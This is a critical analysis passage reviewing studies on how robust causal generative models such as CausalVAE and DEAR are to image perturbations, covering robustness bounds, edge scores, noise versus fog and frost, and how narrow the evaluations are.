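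$\lambda_1(P)$ alone isn't enough to predict which model is more robust. Benhamza and colleagues (2026) give the same value, 1.71, for Pendulum and CelebA(BEARD), yet the ordinary models mostly did better on Pendulum and the causal models did better on CelebA(BEARD). They attribute the difference to the models' Lipschitz constants but don't report measuring them. Without those measurements, the theory is compatible with either result, so neither tests it.

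A model with a smaller guaranteed margin also isn't necessarily less robust in practice. In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021), Barrett, Camuto and colleagues estimated the actual margins of VAEs with controlled Lipschitz constants, and all exceeded the theoretical bounds. They call this looseness "perhaps unavoidable" because it is so demanding to guarantee a margin before seeing the input. On average, these VAEs had larger margins than a standard VAE, even though they had no causal graph. If the main aim is to resist small perturbations, one could therefore control the Lipschitz constants directly.

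### Does the graph explain the noise results?

The edge scores agree with the 2025 ranking under noise on both datasets. On Pendulum, the two shadow variables have the higher total scores. On CelebA(SMILE), eyes open comes first, mouth open second, and gender and smile tie for last. However, Benhamza and colleagues developed the score after seeing these results, so the agreement is not an independent test.

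Counting each variable's incoming arrows gives the same ranking as the edge score, so the experiments can't distinguish the edge score from this much simpler rule. On CelebA(SMILE), eyes open has three incoming arrows, mouth open has two, and gender and smile have none. On Pendulum, both shadow variables have two, and angle and light have none. A graph in which a variable with one parent has many effects could distinguish the two rules, because the edge score also counts the paths leading onward from a variable.

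A more serious objection is that the calculation ignores the encoder's error in the angle, which do(angle = 0) removes in addition to cutting arrows. The theory keeps the angle's noise term and therefore leaves $\lambda_1(P)$ unchanged. The bound is still valid, but it is looser than necessary.

If we leave out the noise term of whichever variable the intervention sets, do(angle = 0) on the Pendulum graph with arrows of strength 1 leaves three sources of error:

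$$\text{light} = u_2, \qquad \text{position} = u_2 + u_3, \qquad \text{length} = u_2 + u_4$$

The most that these equations can lengthen an error is 1.93. Under do(length = 0), the remaining equations are

$$\text{angle} = u_1, \qquad \text{light} = u_2, \qquad \text{position} = u_1 + u_2 + u_3$$

The largest possible lengthening is again 1.93, and by symmetry the other two interventions have the same maximum. The graph alone therefore gives no reason to expect the shadow interventions to be more robust. On CelebA(SMILE), gender and smile still rank last after the same correction, at 2.88, but eyes open and mouth open tie at 1.93.

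Another possible explanation is that noise affects some variables more than others. Noise hides the end of a thin shadow more easily than the tilt of the pendulum. If the encoder makes its largest errors on the shadow variables, setting one of them removes a larger error than setting the angle does. Similarly, whether the eyes are open affects only a small part of a face, whereas gender affects much of it. The scaling of FID by picture area could also contribute to the pattern.

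Researchers could test this explanation on Pendulum by comparing the encoder's estimates of all four variables before and after adding noise. If the errors are similar for every variable, the explanation fails. If the errors are concentrated in the shadow, the explanation can account for the ranking without the edge score.

### Why the theory suits mild noise better than fog or frost

The only property of a perturbation that affects the bound is its size, $\lVert\delta\rVert$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. For a 96×96-pixel Pendulum image, Gaussian noise at severity 1 has a size of about 9. Fog at severity 1 has a size of at least 50 if the cloud has an average value of 0.5, because it then changes the white background by 0.3 on average. A guarantee that covers small changes is therefore more likely to cover mild noise than fog. Whether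 it covers the noise depends on the models' margins, which the 2026 paper doesn't report.

Frost can change a face image just as much. At severity 5, an ice pixel with a value of 0.8 raises a mid-grey pixel by 0.4, five times the typical change from Gaussian noise at severity 1. The 2025 study's theory was intended for imperceptible perturbations, and heavy frost is far from imperceptible.

The size of a perturbation also doesn't indicate what has changed. Measured by the pixel distance used to match severities, erasing a small shadow is a smaller change than adding the mildest Gaussian noise. A robustness margin large enough to cover that noise would therefore also require the model to generate nearly the same image whether or not the input contains the shadow.

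Mild noise affects all parts of the scene about equally, so overall error amplification by the graph is a reasonable thing to measure. Fog can hide the shadow but leave the pendulum readable, so its effect depends mostly on which variable the encoder gets wrong and whether the intervention replaces that variable. This difference may explain why the published pattern across interventions concerns only noise.

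### Other kinds of shift

Claims that causal models are robust are often about changes other than damaged pixels, such as new interventions. Shen and colleagues showed that DEAR could generate images for interventions that never occurred in its training data. They argue that this works because a model that knows the correct graph can learn the equations linking the variables from ordinary data, then reuse the rest when an intervention replaces one. A model that does this well could still have an encoder that fails on grainy images.

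The workshop paper *Hypothesis Testing using Causal and Causal Variational Generative Models* describes a test closer to that claim. The researchers split the data so that the test cases were similar to the training cases but came from a different distribution. Models with causal knowledge generalized better than VAEs and ordinary prediction networks. Causal structure may therefore help more when the causes take new values than when the pixels are damaged, although the two kinds of test used different models and data.

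Research on classifiers has also produced mixed results. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) discusses Nastl and Hardt's finding that models using only causal features consistently did worse in new settings than models using all available features. In theory, the causal features should have given more stable predictions.

### Which findings depend on the perturbations

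Both studies use the same sixteen perturbations, so the second doesn't test whether that set is representative. Other sets of perturbations could change the findings to different degrees.

| Finding | How it depends on the perturbations |
|---|---|
| Contrast or frost does the most damage, JPEG compression the least | Strongly; different severity constants could change the order |
| DEAR is the most robust of the three causal models | Possibly; an average with fewer noises and blurs could favour another model |
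| Interventions on effects are more robust than those on root causes | The evidence is limited to four related types of noise |
| VAE and BiGAN beat CausalVAE and DEAR on Pendulum | This holds for "most perturbations", and half of the sixteen are noises or blurs |
| Robustness varies with the intervention | Less; the result needs only some perturbations that affect variables unequally |
| $\lambda_1(P)$ alone doesn't determine whether causal models do better | Little; the same perturbations gave opposite results on two datasets with the same value |
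| The edge score overestimates decreases in $\lambda_1(P)$ | Not at all; this is a mathematical result |

The range of models and data is also narrow. All the images come from Pendulum or CelebA, and every graph has four variables. The 2025 study used only one training run per model and dataset, so a difference between DEAR and SCM-VAE could partly reflect luck. Neither study includes hierarchical VAEs, which have several layers of latent variables and did best on most datasets and measures in Melistas and colleagues' benchmark for counterfactual images.

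Both studies rely on FID and assume that the causal graph is known. The 2026 paper describes its FID network as pre-trained, whereas the 2025 study used one fine-tuned on each dataset, so their FIDs aren't comparable. Retraining each model several times and publishing a separate score for every perturbation would show which rankings are consistent across training runs and perturbations.
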